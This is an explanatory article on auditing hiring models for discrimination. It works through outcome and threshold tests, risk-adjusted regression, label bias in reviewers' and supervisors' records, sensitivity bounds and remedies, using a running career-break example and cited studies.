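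Something similar could happen in hiring if a model's estimates are more precise for one group than another. Suppose local and foreign graduates are equally able on average, but the model has better information about local universities. Its estimates will be more spread out for local graduates and closer to the average for foreign ones. An employer that advances most applicants will reject more of the local graduates, and those it advances will do better on average. The test would wrongly suggest that local graduates faced a higher threshold.

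The two rates can even point in the wrong direction. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine police who search 71% of the drivers they stop from one group and 64% from another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Two different sets of thresholds produce exactly these figures:

| | Suspicion needed to search the first group | Suspicion needed to search the second group | Is the ratio monotonic? |
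|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 30% | 35% | Yes |
| Second possibility | 30% | 25% | No |

The police are harsher on the first group in one case and on the second group in the other.

Simoiu and colleagues' threshold test is designed to estimate the thresholds themselves, using data from many police departments. It assumes that drivers' chances of carrying contraband follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 defined here by its mean and spread. For each group in each department, the mean and the spread each combine a group effect and a department effect. The threshold can differ for every combination of group and department.

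An auditor could replace departments with jobs, but two groups would provide slightly too little information. With 50 jobs, two groups give 200 observed rates for estimating 202 unknowns, and adding a third group raises those numbers to 300 and 254. Jung and colleagues object that the test's estimates depend on its prior assumptions and the shape of its curves as well as the data.

### Evidence from outside and inside hiring

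Gaebler and Goel found that the monotonic condition held approximately in data on loan defaults, reoffending, police searches and law graduates' bar exam results. They then used these data to simulate different thresholds. When the combined test gave a result, it was nearly always right about the direction of discrimination. The ordinary outcome test often suggested discrimination against the group that decision-makers had favoured.

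They then applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California. The signs are reversed here because a search is unwelcome. Police apply a lower standard of suspicion to a group if they search its members more often and find contraband less often. The test indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 of 56 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32.

None of these datasets is about hiring, and a model's precision may differ more between groups of job applicants. An auditor with a good holdout set can check the condition by plotting B's share of applicants at each estimated chance of success.

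Academic publishing may be the closest parallel to hiring. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied 10,416 borderline submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Papers without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than others with the same reviewer scores. If these papers had faced a higher bar, both the accepted and the rejected ones should have later done better than other papers that received the same decision, for example by attracting more citations. The researchers could often trace rejected papers to other publications. None of their 27 tests found a significant difference of this kind.

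Ibrahim and colleagues don't treat this as proof of fairness. The gap was 3.4 points when a preprint had revealed the authors' identities and 0.2 points otherwise, so the people making the final decisions may have used institutions to predict quality. If those predictions were accurate, borderline papers from both groups would do equally well, and an outcome test wouldn't detect the use of institutions. Similarly, a screening model could use applicants' sex as an accurate predictor of performance and still pass the test.

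Autor and Scarborough used a related method to study a retailer whose 1,363 stores introduced a job test. Minority applicants scored lower on the test, but it had no measurable effect on minority hiring. Median job tenure rose by more than 10%, and productivity gains were similarly large for minority and other hires. Autor and Scarborough conclude that both the test and the informal screening it replaced were probably unbiased. That inference relies on their model of hiring, because the gains are averages over all hires. *A Robust Test of Prejudice for Discrimination Experiments* (Martin and Marx, 2021) develops an outcome-based test of prejudice for experiments and applies it to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study.

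Some employers have the data needed for the combined test. *Getting Hired* analyses a US service organisation's records of who applied over 16 months, who was hired, and how the new hires were rated after one, three and six months.

### Risk-adjusted regression

With more detailed records, an auditor can use the method that Jung and colleagues call risk-adjusted regression, which controls only for each applicant's estimated chance of success. The estimate, μ, draws on everything on file, including group membership, and the regression is

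log-odds of selection = θ*g* + *h*(μ)

Here *g* is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and *h* is a flexible curve. A negative θ means the employer selects members of B less often than members of A who are equally likely to succeed.

Controlling for every recorded feature separately can hide a disparity, as controlling for career breaks did earlier. Jung and colleagues illustrate this included-variable bias with the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have compared Black and white employees with the same education and missed much of the rule's effect. Risk-adjusted regression accounts for a diploma only to the extent that it predicts success.

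The choice of controls can greatly change the measured disparity. Among pedestrians whom New York police stopped between 2008 and 2011, the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people, even though the white pedestrians were more likely to be carrying a weapon. Controlling for everything on record reduced this ratio to about 1.2. Controlling only for the estimated chance of finding a weapon gave a substantially higher ratio than 1.2. In a simulation where Jung and colleagues knew the true disparity, their method recovered it almost exactly, while the usual regression greatly underestimated it.

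The method needs each applicant's group, the decision, and all the information available when the employer made it. It also needs reliable outcomes for the people selected, because the auditor uses them to estimate how the rejected applicants would have done. Unrecorded information could distort those estimates, so Jung and colleagues add a sensitivity check. They assume an unrecorded trait exists, vary how common it is and how strongly it affects selection and success, and check whether the disparity remains.

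In the running example, an auditor with fair performance data could learn from the ten people with career breaks who advanced that breaks don't predict failure. If the rest of the application shows who is able, the regression will compare the selection rates of able people, which are 80% in A and 62.5% in B. But if the model had rejected all 100 people with breaks, the auditor would have no outcomes to show whether breaks predict failure.

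### The combined test misses the career-break penalty

The combined test does worse on the running example, where the model selects 31% of B and 38% of A. With fair performance records, 80.6% of those selected from B succeed, compared with 84.2% from A. The test is inconclusive because B has the lower selection rate but not the higher success rate.

To allow for chance, Gaebler and Goel suggest testing each sign separately and using the larger of the two one-tailed p-values. These are about 0.0005 for the lower selection rate and 0.89 for the higher success rate, so the combined p-value is 0.89, which is far from significant.

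The problem is that the test is designed to detect a different threshold, while this model gives one feature the wrong weight. The monotonic condition isn't the cause, because 40% of each group can do the job. Without the penalty for career breaks, the model would select 380 people from B, of whom 320 could do the job. The table compares two ways of reducing the number selected to 310.

| Why 70 fewer people from B advance | Able people among the remaining 310 | Success rate |
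|---|---|---|
| A higher cutoff removes 70 borderline people, 40 of whom can't do the job | 290 | 93.5% |
| The career-break penalty removes 70 able people | 250 | 80.6% |

A higher cutoff mostly removes weaker candidates, so the success rate rises. The career-break penalty removes only able people, so it falls.

Gaebler and Goel's definition of discrimination covers some scoring errors. If a bank underestimates everyone in a group and applies the same cutoff to all applicants, that group in effect faces a higher cutoff. But the model in the example underestimates only the 10% of group B who have career breaks.

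An auditor who suspects career breaks can directly compare people with and without breaks, instead of groups B and A. The model selects 10% of those with breaks and 36% of everyone else, and 100% and 82% of those selected succeed. The lower selection rate and higher success rate now both point to a higher threshold for people with breaks. But the sample is still small. If the true success rate were 82%, ten out of ten would succeed about 14% of the time by chance. It would take about 16 such hires, all successful, to bring that below 5%.

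## Measuring errors when the recorded outcomes are biased

The earlier error rates depend on the past reviewers' labels being correct, and the comparisons of success rates depend on managers recording performance fairly. Label bias violates both assumptions.

The table corrects the reviewers' labels for the 100 able applicants with career breaks in the running example. Group A's figures don't change, because all its labels were right.

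| | Group A | Group B, by the labels | Group B, by ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 240/300 = 80% | 250/400 = 62.5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 70/700 = 10% | 60/600 = 10% |
| Precision | 84.2% | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| Share of rejected applicants who are suitable | 12.9% | 8.7% | 21.7% |

Correcting the labels reveals a gap in true positive rates and reverses the gap in the last row. The model's rejections from B included nearly twice as many able people as those from A, although they looked safer under the uncorrected labels.

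### How wrong labels distort a gap

Suppose the labels miss a share *q* of a group's able members but never credit anyone who can't do the job. If the model advances a share *t* of the able people with correct labels and a share *v* of those with wrong ones, then

true positive rate = (1 − *q*)*t* + *qv*

For group B, this is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.625. An auditor who relies on the labels measures only *t*, which is 80%, and misses the gap because the model learned to reject most of the people the reviewers rejected.

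Labels can exaggerate a gap when a model is good at spotting able applicants whom the reviewers missed. Suppose another employer's reviewers overlooked 100 self-taught programmers among the 400 able applicants from B. Its model uses coding test results and advances 90 of those 100 and 190 of the other 300. The true positive rate is 280/400, or 70%, but the rate calculated from the labels is 190/300, or 63%. If the rate in A is 80%, the labels make a gap of 10 percentage points look like a gap of 17.

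Wrong labels also affect false positive rates, which can mislead an employer choosing between models. The next table compares the original model with two others that differ only in how many of the 100 applicants with career breaks they advance. In group A, all three have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| Applicants with breaks whom the model advances | True positive rate in B, by the labels | False positive rate in B, by the labels | True positive rate in B, by ability |
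|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 80% | 10% | 62.5% |
| 50 of 100 | 80% | 15.7% | 72.5% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Only the original model satisfies equalized odds when errors are measured against the labels. The model with no career-break penalty looks worst, because it seems to advance unsuitable people from B twice as often as unsuitable people from A. The middle model disadvantages able people in B but appears to favour them when measured against the labels. An employer that chose the model with the smallest measured gaps would therefore keep the full penalty.

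*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) analyses which fairness criteria remain reliable despite this kind of error. It assumes that an earlier decision-maker recognised qualified members of the disadvantaged group at a constant rate, whatever else was in their applications. Under that assumption, a decision rule that equalises selection rates or true positive rates on the biased data also equalises them in reality, but one that equalises false positive rates does not.

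In the running example, everyone with a wrong label has a career break, which the model can detect from its inputs. If the reviewers had instead mislabelled a random quarter of B's able applicants, the model could not have distinguished them from the other able applicants, so *v* would equal *t* in the formula above and the measured true positive rate would be right.

### Random mistakes are a different problem

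Favier, Calders and colleagues (*How to be fair?*, 2024) define label bias as changes to the label whose probability depends on a person's group and true label. For simplicity, they assume that nothing else about the person affects this probability, which rules out errors tied to career breaks. Under random label noise, by contrast, every label has the same chance of being wrong.

Suppose the reviewers had ignored career breaks but mislabeled a random 10% of people in each group. Suppose also that the model still advanced 80% of able people in A, 62.5% in B, and 10% of the other people in each group. In A, the reviewers would label 360 able people and 60 others suitable, and the model would advance 294 of these 420, or 70%. In B, it would advance 231 of 420, or 55%. The gap would shrink from 17.5 points to 15, but the auditor would still see it.

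Random noise can also create a gap if the groups have different base rates. Suppose 40% of A but only 20% of B can do the job, and a model advances 80% of those who can and 10% of those who can't in both groups. With the same 10% noise, the measured true positive rates are 70% in A and 58% in B. The rate falls further in B because people who can't do the job make up 31% of those labelled suitable there, compared with 14% in A.

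Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, randomly flipped up to 30% of test labels in several datasets. In each one, the measured calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. They attribute this to the smallest group having few records. But flipping the same percentage of labels should have about the same average effect in a group of any size, so differences in the groups' base rates or initial calibration may be part of the explanation.

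Having two people label each application helps expose random mistakes, since they will rarely make the same one, but it does little to expose prejudices they share. Two reviewers who both distrust career breaks will agree, and the employer may take their agreement as a sign that the labels are reliable.

### Gaps in supervisors' ratings

Performance ratings can be biased too. The usual measure of a gap between groups is the standardised difference

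*d* = (average rating in A − average rating in B) / standard deviation of the ratings

Suppose the two groups work equally well, but supervisors rate members of B 0.3 standard deviations lower for the same work. If ratings follow a bell curve and 80% of hires from A are rated satisfactory, only about 71% of hires from B will be. Cleary's regression will make the model appear to overrate members of B, and the outcome test may make it appear that B was hired under a lower standard. An employer that acted on either result would make it harder for people in B to get hired.

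The same gap would appear if the supervisors were accurate and the hires from B did worse work. Even then, the cause might be less training or worse shifts rather than lower ability. An auditor can't separate these explanations using average ratings alone, so any estimate of how much of the gap is bias depends on the other data the auditor compares the ratings with.

Suppose the groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations in ratings but only 0.1 in the number of errors found in a later inspection. The remaining 0.2 may be bias, or it may reflect something the error count leaves out, such as helping colleagues. Counts can be biased too, because a supervisor who assigns the best sales territories to members of A will also raise their sales.

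An auditor can also compare how supervisors from group A and group B rate the same employees. If the rating gap is 0.4 among supervisors from A and 0.1 among those from B, at least one set of supervisors is probably biased, unless they see different parts of the work. The true gap could still be 0.1, 0.4 or some other value. If both sets of ratings show the same gap, the supervisors may be right or may share a prejudice.

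### Repairing labels from a field experiment

Label bias is easier to measure when the groups are known to be equally qualified. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used a field experiment on age discrimination (Neumark, Burn and Button, 2019). The experimenters sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 openings for retail sales, administrative, cleaning and security jobs in 11 US cities. The fictitious applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old and had comparable skills. Employers called back the middle group 18% less often than the youngest, and the oldest group 35% less often.

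Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups, which left callback rates of 19% for younger applicants and 14% for older ones. They trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and a neural network to predict callbacks from the résumé details and the applicant's age. Each model then advanced the 16% of test applicants with the highest predicted chance of a callback. The measure of fairness was

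gap = false positive rate of younger applicants − false positive rate of older applicants

A positive gap means that, among applicants labeled unsuitable, the model advances younger ones more often. Without correction, the random forest's gap was 0.038.

They first tried a common remedy, which is to delete older applicants without callbacks from the training data at random until both groups have the same callback rate. The gap became −0.031, as if the model now slightly favoured older applicants. But the test labels still came from employers who had discriminated, so they repaired those too:

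1. Fit a random forest to the training data to predict callbacks.
2. Use it to predict each test applicant's chance of a callback twice, once as a younger person and once as an older one, with everything else unchanged. The first prediction minus the second is *τ*, the estimated effect of being younger.
3. Find the younger applicant with a callback who has the largest *τ*, and change the label to a rejection. Change one older applicant's rejection to a callback.
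4. Repeat until both groups have the same callback rate.

| Training data | Test labels | Gap | Gap with discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Original | −0.031 | −0.038 |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Repaired | 0.042 | 0.133 |
| Labels repaired | Repaired | 0.017 | 0.049 |

These results are for the random forest. With repaired test labels, the model appeared to disadvantage older applicants, though it had seemed to favour them before. The neural network's gap for the middle row was 0.095. Repairing the training labels as well reduced the random forest's gap to 0.017 and lowered its AUC by about one percentage point. For the last column, Sariola and colleagues removed older applicants with callbacks until the difference in callback rates was about ten points.

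Sariola and colleagues also simulated a link between age and a skill. The original experiment assigned Spanish independently of age, and applicants who spoke it got more callbacks. They dropped older Spanish speakers and younger non-speakers until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish. For models trained on equalised callback rates, repairing the test labels changed the gap from −0.08 to 0.145 for the random forest and from −0.11 to 0.27 for the neural network.

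The change of sign is plausible. In the running example, a model without the career-break penalty seemed to favour group B because the labels counted able people from B as mistakes. The size of the change is less certain.

### Doubts about the repair

The repair makes callback rates equal across groups, which is right only if the groups are equally qualified. The field experiment made them so by design, but an employer's real applicants may not be. The Spanish simulation arguably breaks the assumption too, because if Spanish is useful in these jobs, the younger applicants in the altered data are better qualified on average.

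Sariola (2025), in *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems*, describes a related test in which one group was deliberately made better qualified. Under that condition, popular treatments that equalise outcomes began to create discrimination. The repair also equalises outcomes, so it seems open to the same objection.

Another difficulty is that changing the labels changes the measured gap even though the model's decisions stay the same, and the result depends on whose labels change. In an illustration by Sariola and colleagues, each age group has 100 people with negative labels. The model advances 30 of them in the younger group and 20 in the older group, a gap of 0.10. The researchers then change 20 labels in each group.

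| People whose labels change | Younger false positive rate | Older false positive rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30/100 | 20/100 | 0.10 |
| 20 in each group, 15 of whom the model advanced | 45/120 | 5/80 | 0.31 |
| 20 in each group, none of whom the model advanced | 30/120 | 20/80 | 0 |

The middle row is their example. In the last row, the same number of labels change, but the gap disappears. Changing the right people's labels therefore matters as much as changing the right number, as Favier and colleagues also stress.

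The published method's text and its printed algorithm disagree about which labels to change. According to the text, the repair should change the labels "most likely influenced by discrimination", which for older applicants means those with the largest *τ*, who would have gained most from being younger. The algorithm instead picks the older applicant with the smallest *τ*. Suppose one rejected older applicant had a 10% predicted chance of a callback and would have had 30% if younger, while another had 25% and would have had 20%. According to the text, the first applicant's label should change, but the algorithm changes the second's. The algorithm in the extended 2025 version contains the same line.

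If the experiments followed the printed line, the repair may have exaggerated the bias against older applicants. People with a small *τ* tend to have a relatively good predicted chance as older applicants, so a similar model is more likely to advance them. Changing their labels turns false positives into correct decisions, which lowers the older group's false positive rate.

The reported gap between the false positive rates moved by 7.3 points, more than the necessary label changes could produce. Equalising the callback rates takes about 408 label changes in each group. The published counts show 10,896 younger and 21,945 older applicants without callbacks, so even if the model had advanced everyone whose label changed, the younger false positive rate could have risen by at most 3.6 points and the older one fallen by at most 1.9, a total of 5.5. The random forests may have differed between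 the two evaluations, or the repair may have changed more labels than necessary. The repair algorithm stops only when the two callback rates are exactly equal, which may never happen in groups of different sizes.

The models also predicted callbacks poorly. The uncorrected random forest had an AUC of 0.576, and its accuracy of 78% was lower than the 84% a model would get by predicting that nobody receives a callback. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' true quality and that the repair may introduce new biases.

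With data like these, an auditor needs repaired labels only to measure error rates. Because the experimenters made age unrelated to qualifications, a difference in the model's selection rates by age is evidence that age affects its decisions.

### How many wrong labels would change the finding

An auditor can calculate how many labels would have to be wrong to change a conclusion, without guessing which ones are. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) develops this kind of sensitivity analysis for criminal justice, where arrests stand in for crimes. Its main analysis assumes that the records are right for Black defendants but miss some white defendants who reoffended without being caught.

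In hiring, the missed people would be able applicants with an "unsuitable" label. For each group, let *a* be the share of applicants who have a "suitable" label and advance, *b* the share who have that label but don't advance, and *α* the share who are able but have the wrong label. Then

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *α*) ≤ true positive rate ≤ (*a* + *α*) / (*a* + *b* + *α*)

The rate is lowest if the model rejected everyone the reviewers missed, and highest if it advanced them all. In the running example, the model advanced only 70 people from B who were labeled "unsuitable", so the auditor can add at most 70 to the numerator of the upper limit.

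| Able applicants in B with the wrong label | Lowest possible true positive rate | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 20 | 75% | 81% |
| 50 | 69% | 83% |
| 100 | 60% | 78% |

Twenty wrong labels, 2% of the group's applicants, could hide a gap of five percentage points. If 88 or more are wrong, B's true positive rate must be below A's 80%, whichever people the reviewers missed. So an auditor with good reason to think the reviewers missed 100 able people in B could conclude, without identifying any of them, that the model disadvantages the group.

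That conclusion assumes A's labels are correct. If the reviewers also missed 20 able people in A, its true positive rate could be from 76% to 81%, which overlaps with B's range.

Fogliato and colleagues found that small errors in recorded outcomes could overturn results from real data. The COMPAS risk score had appeared well calibrated by race, but a standard test would have rejected that conclusion if just 20 white defendants with a score of eight had reoffended without being arrested. In data from Pennsylvania, a score they built appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but the apparent overestimate could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

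These figures describe the most favourable arrangement of errors, so they show what is possible rather than likely. The ranges can also be too wide to be useful. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants, but if the records missed reoffending by 12% of those defendants, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. Narrowing the range requires evidence about who the missed reoffenders are.

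### When leaving out a feature improves predictions

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that adding a feature can make a model worse at predicting the true outcome when the label is a poor stand-in for that outcome. Model builders often include every feature they have because they expect a feature that doesn't help to get little weight.

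Let *Y* be ability, *Y*′ the label, *Z* the feature in question and *X* everything else in the application. The builder can predict the label with the feature, E[*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*], or without it, E[*Y*′ | *X*]. The theorem says that if

Cov(E[*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*], *Y* | *X*) ≤ 0

then the prediction without *Z* has the same or a lower average squared error as a prediction of ability. The condition means that, among people who are alike in other respects, those to whom the fuller model gives higher scores are no more likely to be able.

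A simpler version applies when predictions are linear in *Z*, as they are whenever *Z* is a yes-or-no feature. Under this version, the model should exclude *Z* if, after accounting for the other features, *Z* is correlated with the label and with ability in opposite directions.

To see why, write the average squared error of a prediction *Ŷ* as

E[*Y*²] + E[*Ŷ*²] − 2E[*YŶ*]

The first term is the same for both models. Leaving out *Z* makes the predictions less spread out, so the second term can't rise. If the condition holds, leaving out *Z* also can't reduce E[*YŶ*], so the third term can't increase the error.

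Career breaks in the running example meet the condition. In group B, all 100 people with a career break are able but labeled "unsuitable". Of the other 900, 300 are able and labeled "suitable". Suppose a simple model predicts suitability for group B from career breaks alone.

| Model | Prediction with a break | Prediction without a break | Squared error against the labels | Squared error against ability |
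|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses breaks | 0% | 33% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Ignores breaks | 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.25 |

An employer that tested both models on the labels would keep the feature, even though the model that ignores it better predicts who can do the job.

Dropping a feature can also help in cases the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose instead that only 30 of the 100 people with breaks can do the job, compared with 370 of the other 900, and the reviewers again reject everyone with a break. A break now predicts both lower ability and a negative label, so the theorem doesn't apply. A model that uses the feature predicts 0% for people with breaks, whose true rate is 30%, while a model without it predicts 37%. The model without it is closer for this group and still more accurate overall.

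To use the theorem, you also need to know whether a feature is positively or negatively related to ability, and you can't learn that from the labels. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people, or checking whether the decision holds under a range of plausible assumptions. They also show that more information does improve predictions of ability if the label errors are independent of all the features. As with Amazon's tool, deleting a feature achieves little if the model can recover it from other details.

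### Getting better outcomes

The most direct remedy is to record something closer to ability. In a well-known example from health care, a commercial tool predicted patients' future medical costs to find those who needed extra care, but Black patients tended to cost less than equally sick white patients because they had less access to treatment. Using a synthetic version of the data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs and checked which patients later had at least three chronic diseases. The model that left out demographics and past spending found more of these high-need patients at every programme size and selected more Black patients.

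Changing which outcome the model predicts can have a similar effect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that Black and white patients rated as high-risk differed significantly when the rating was based on predicted costs, but not when it was based on predicted chronic conditions. Significant differences remained among lower-risk patients.

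An employer can use several outcomes, such as ratings, error counts and length of stay, as long as it reports each one separately. If a model predicts all of them equally well for both groups, that is stronger evidence than any single result, provided the outcomes have different sources of error. When ratings, bonuses and promotions all depend on the same supervisor, using all three adds little evidence beyond using one.

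Work samples, in which people do a short piece of the job, can also cover applicants the employer didn't hire. In the running example, suppose the employer gives a paid work sample to 100 people the reviewers labelled unsuitable, 50 chosen at random from each group. If the test were perfectly accurate, about seven from B and none from A would pass. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 80 trials, so testing 100 people could be enough to reveal the label bias.

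A less accurate test needs more people. If 90% of able people and 10% of the others pass, we would expect about 11 people to pass in B and five in A, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The auditor should also check that the work sample resembles the job. A timed writing exercise might disadvantage non-native speakers even if the job involves little writing.

Blind rating means hiding each person's identity from whoever judges the work. It works better for written reports, code and recorded calls with altered voices than for teamwork, which a stranger can't easily judge. Any details the employer doesn't hide can still bias the reviewers. If the reviewers in the example had not seen names, they would still have seen the career breaks and given the same 100 wrong labels.

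The employer can test whether reviewers respond to breaks by running a flip test on the reviewers instead of the model. Some reviewers get an application with the break, and others get the same application without it. If the labels differ between the two groups, the break affected them. A work sample can help show whether the break should matter for the job.

When none of this is practical, the auditor can still publish bounds. In the example, a report that gave both true positive rates as 80% would be accurate about the labels but misleading about the model. A more useful report would add that 20 wrong labels in group B could hide a five-point gap, and that the reviewers had labelled all 100 applicants with career breaks unsuitable.
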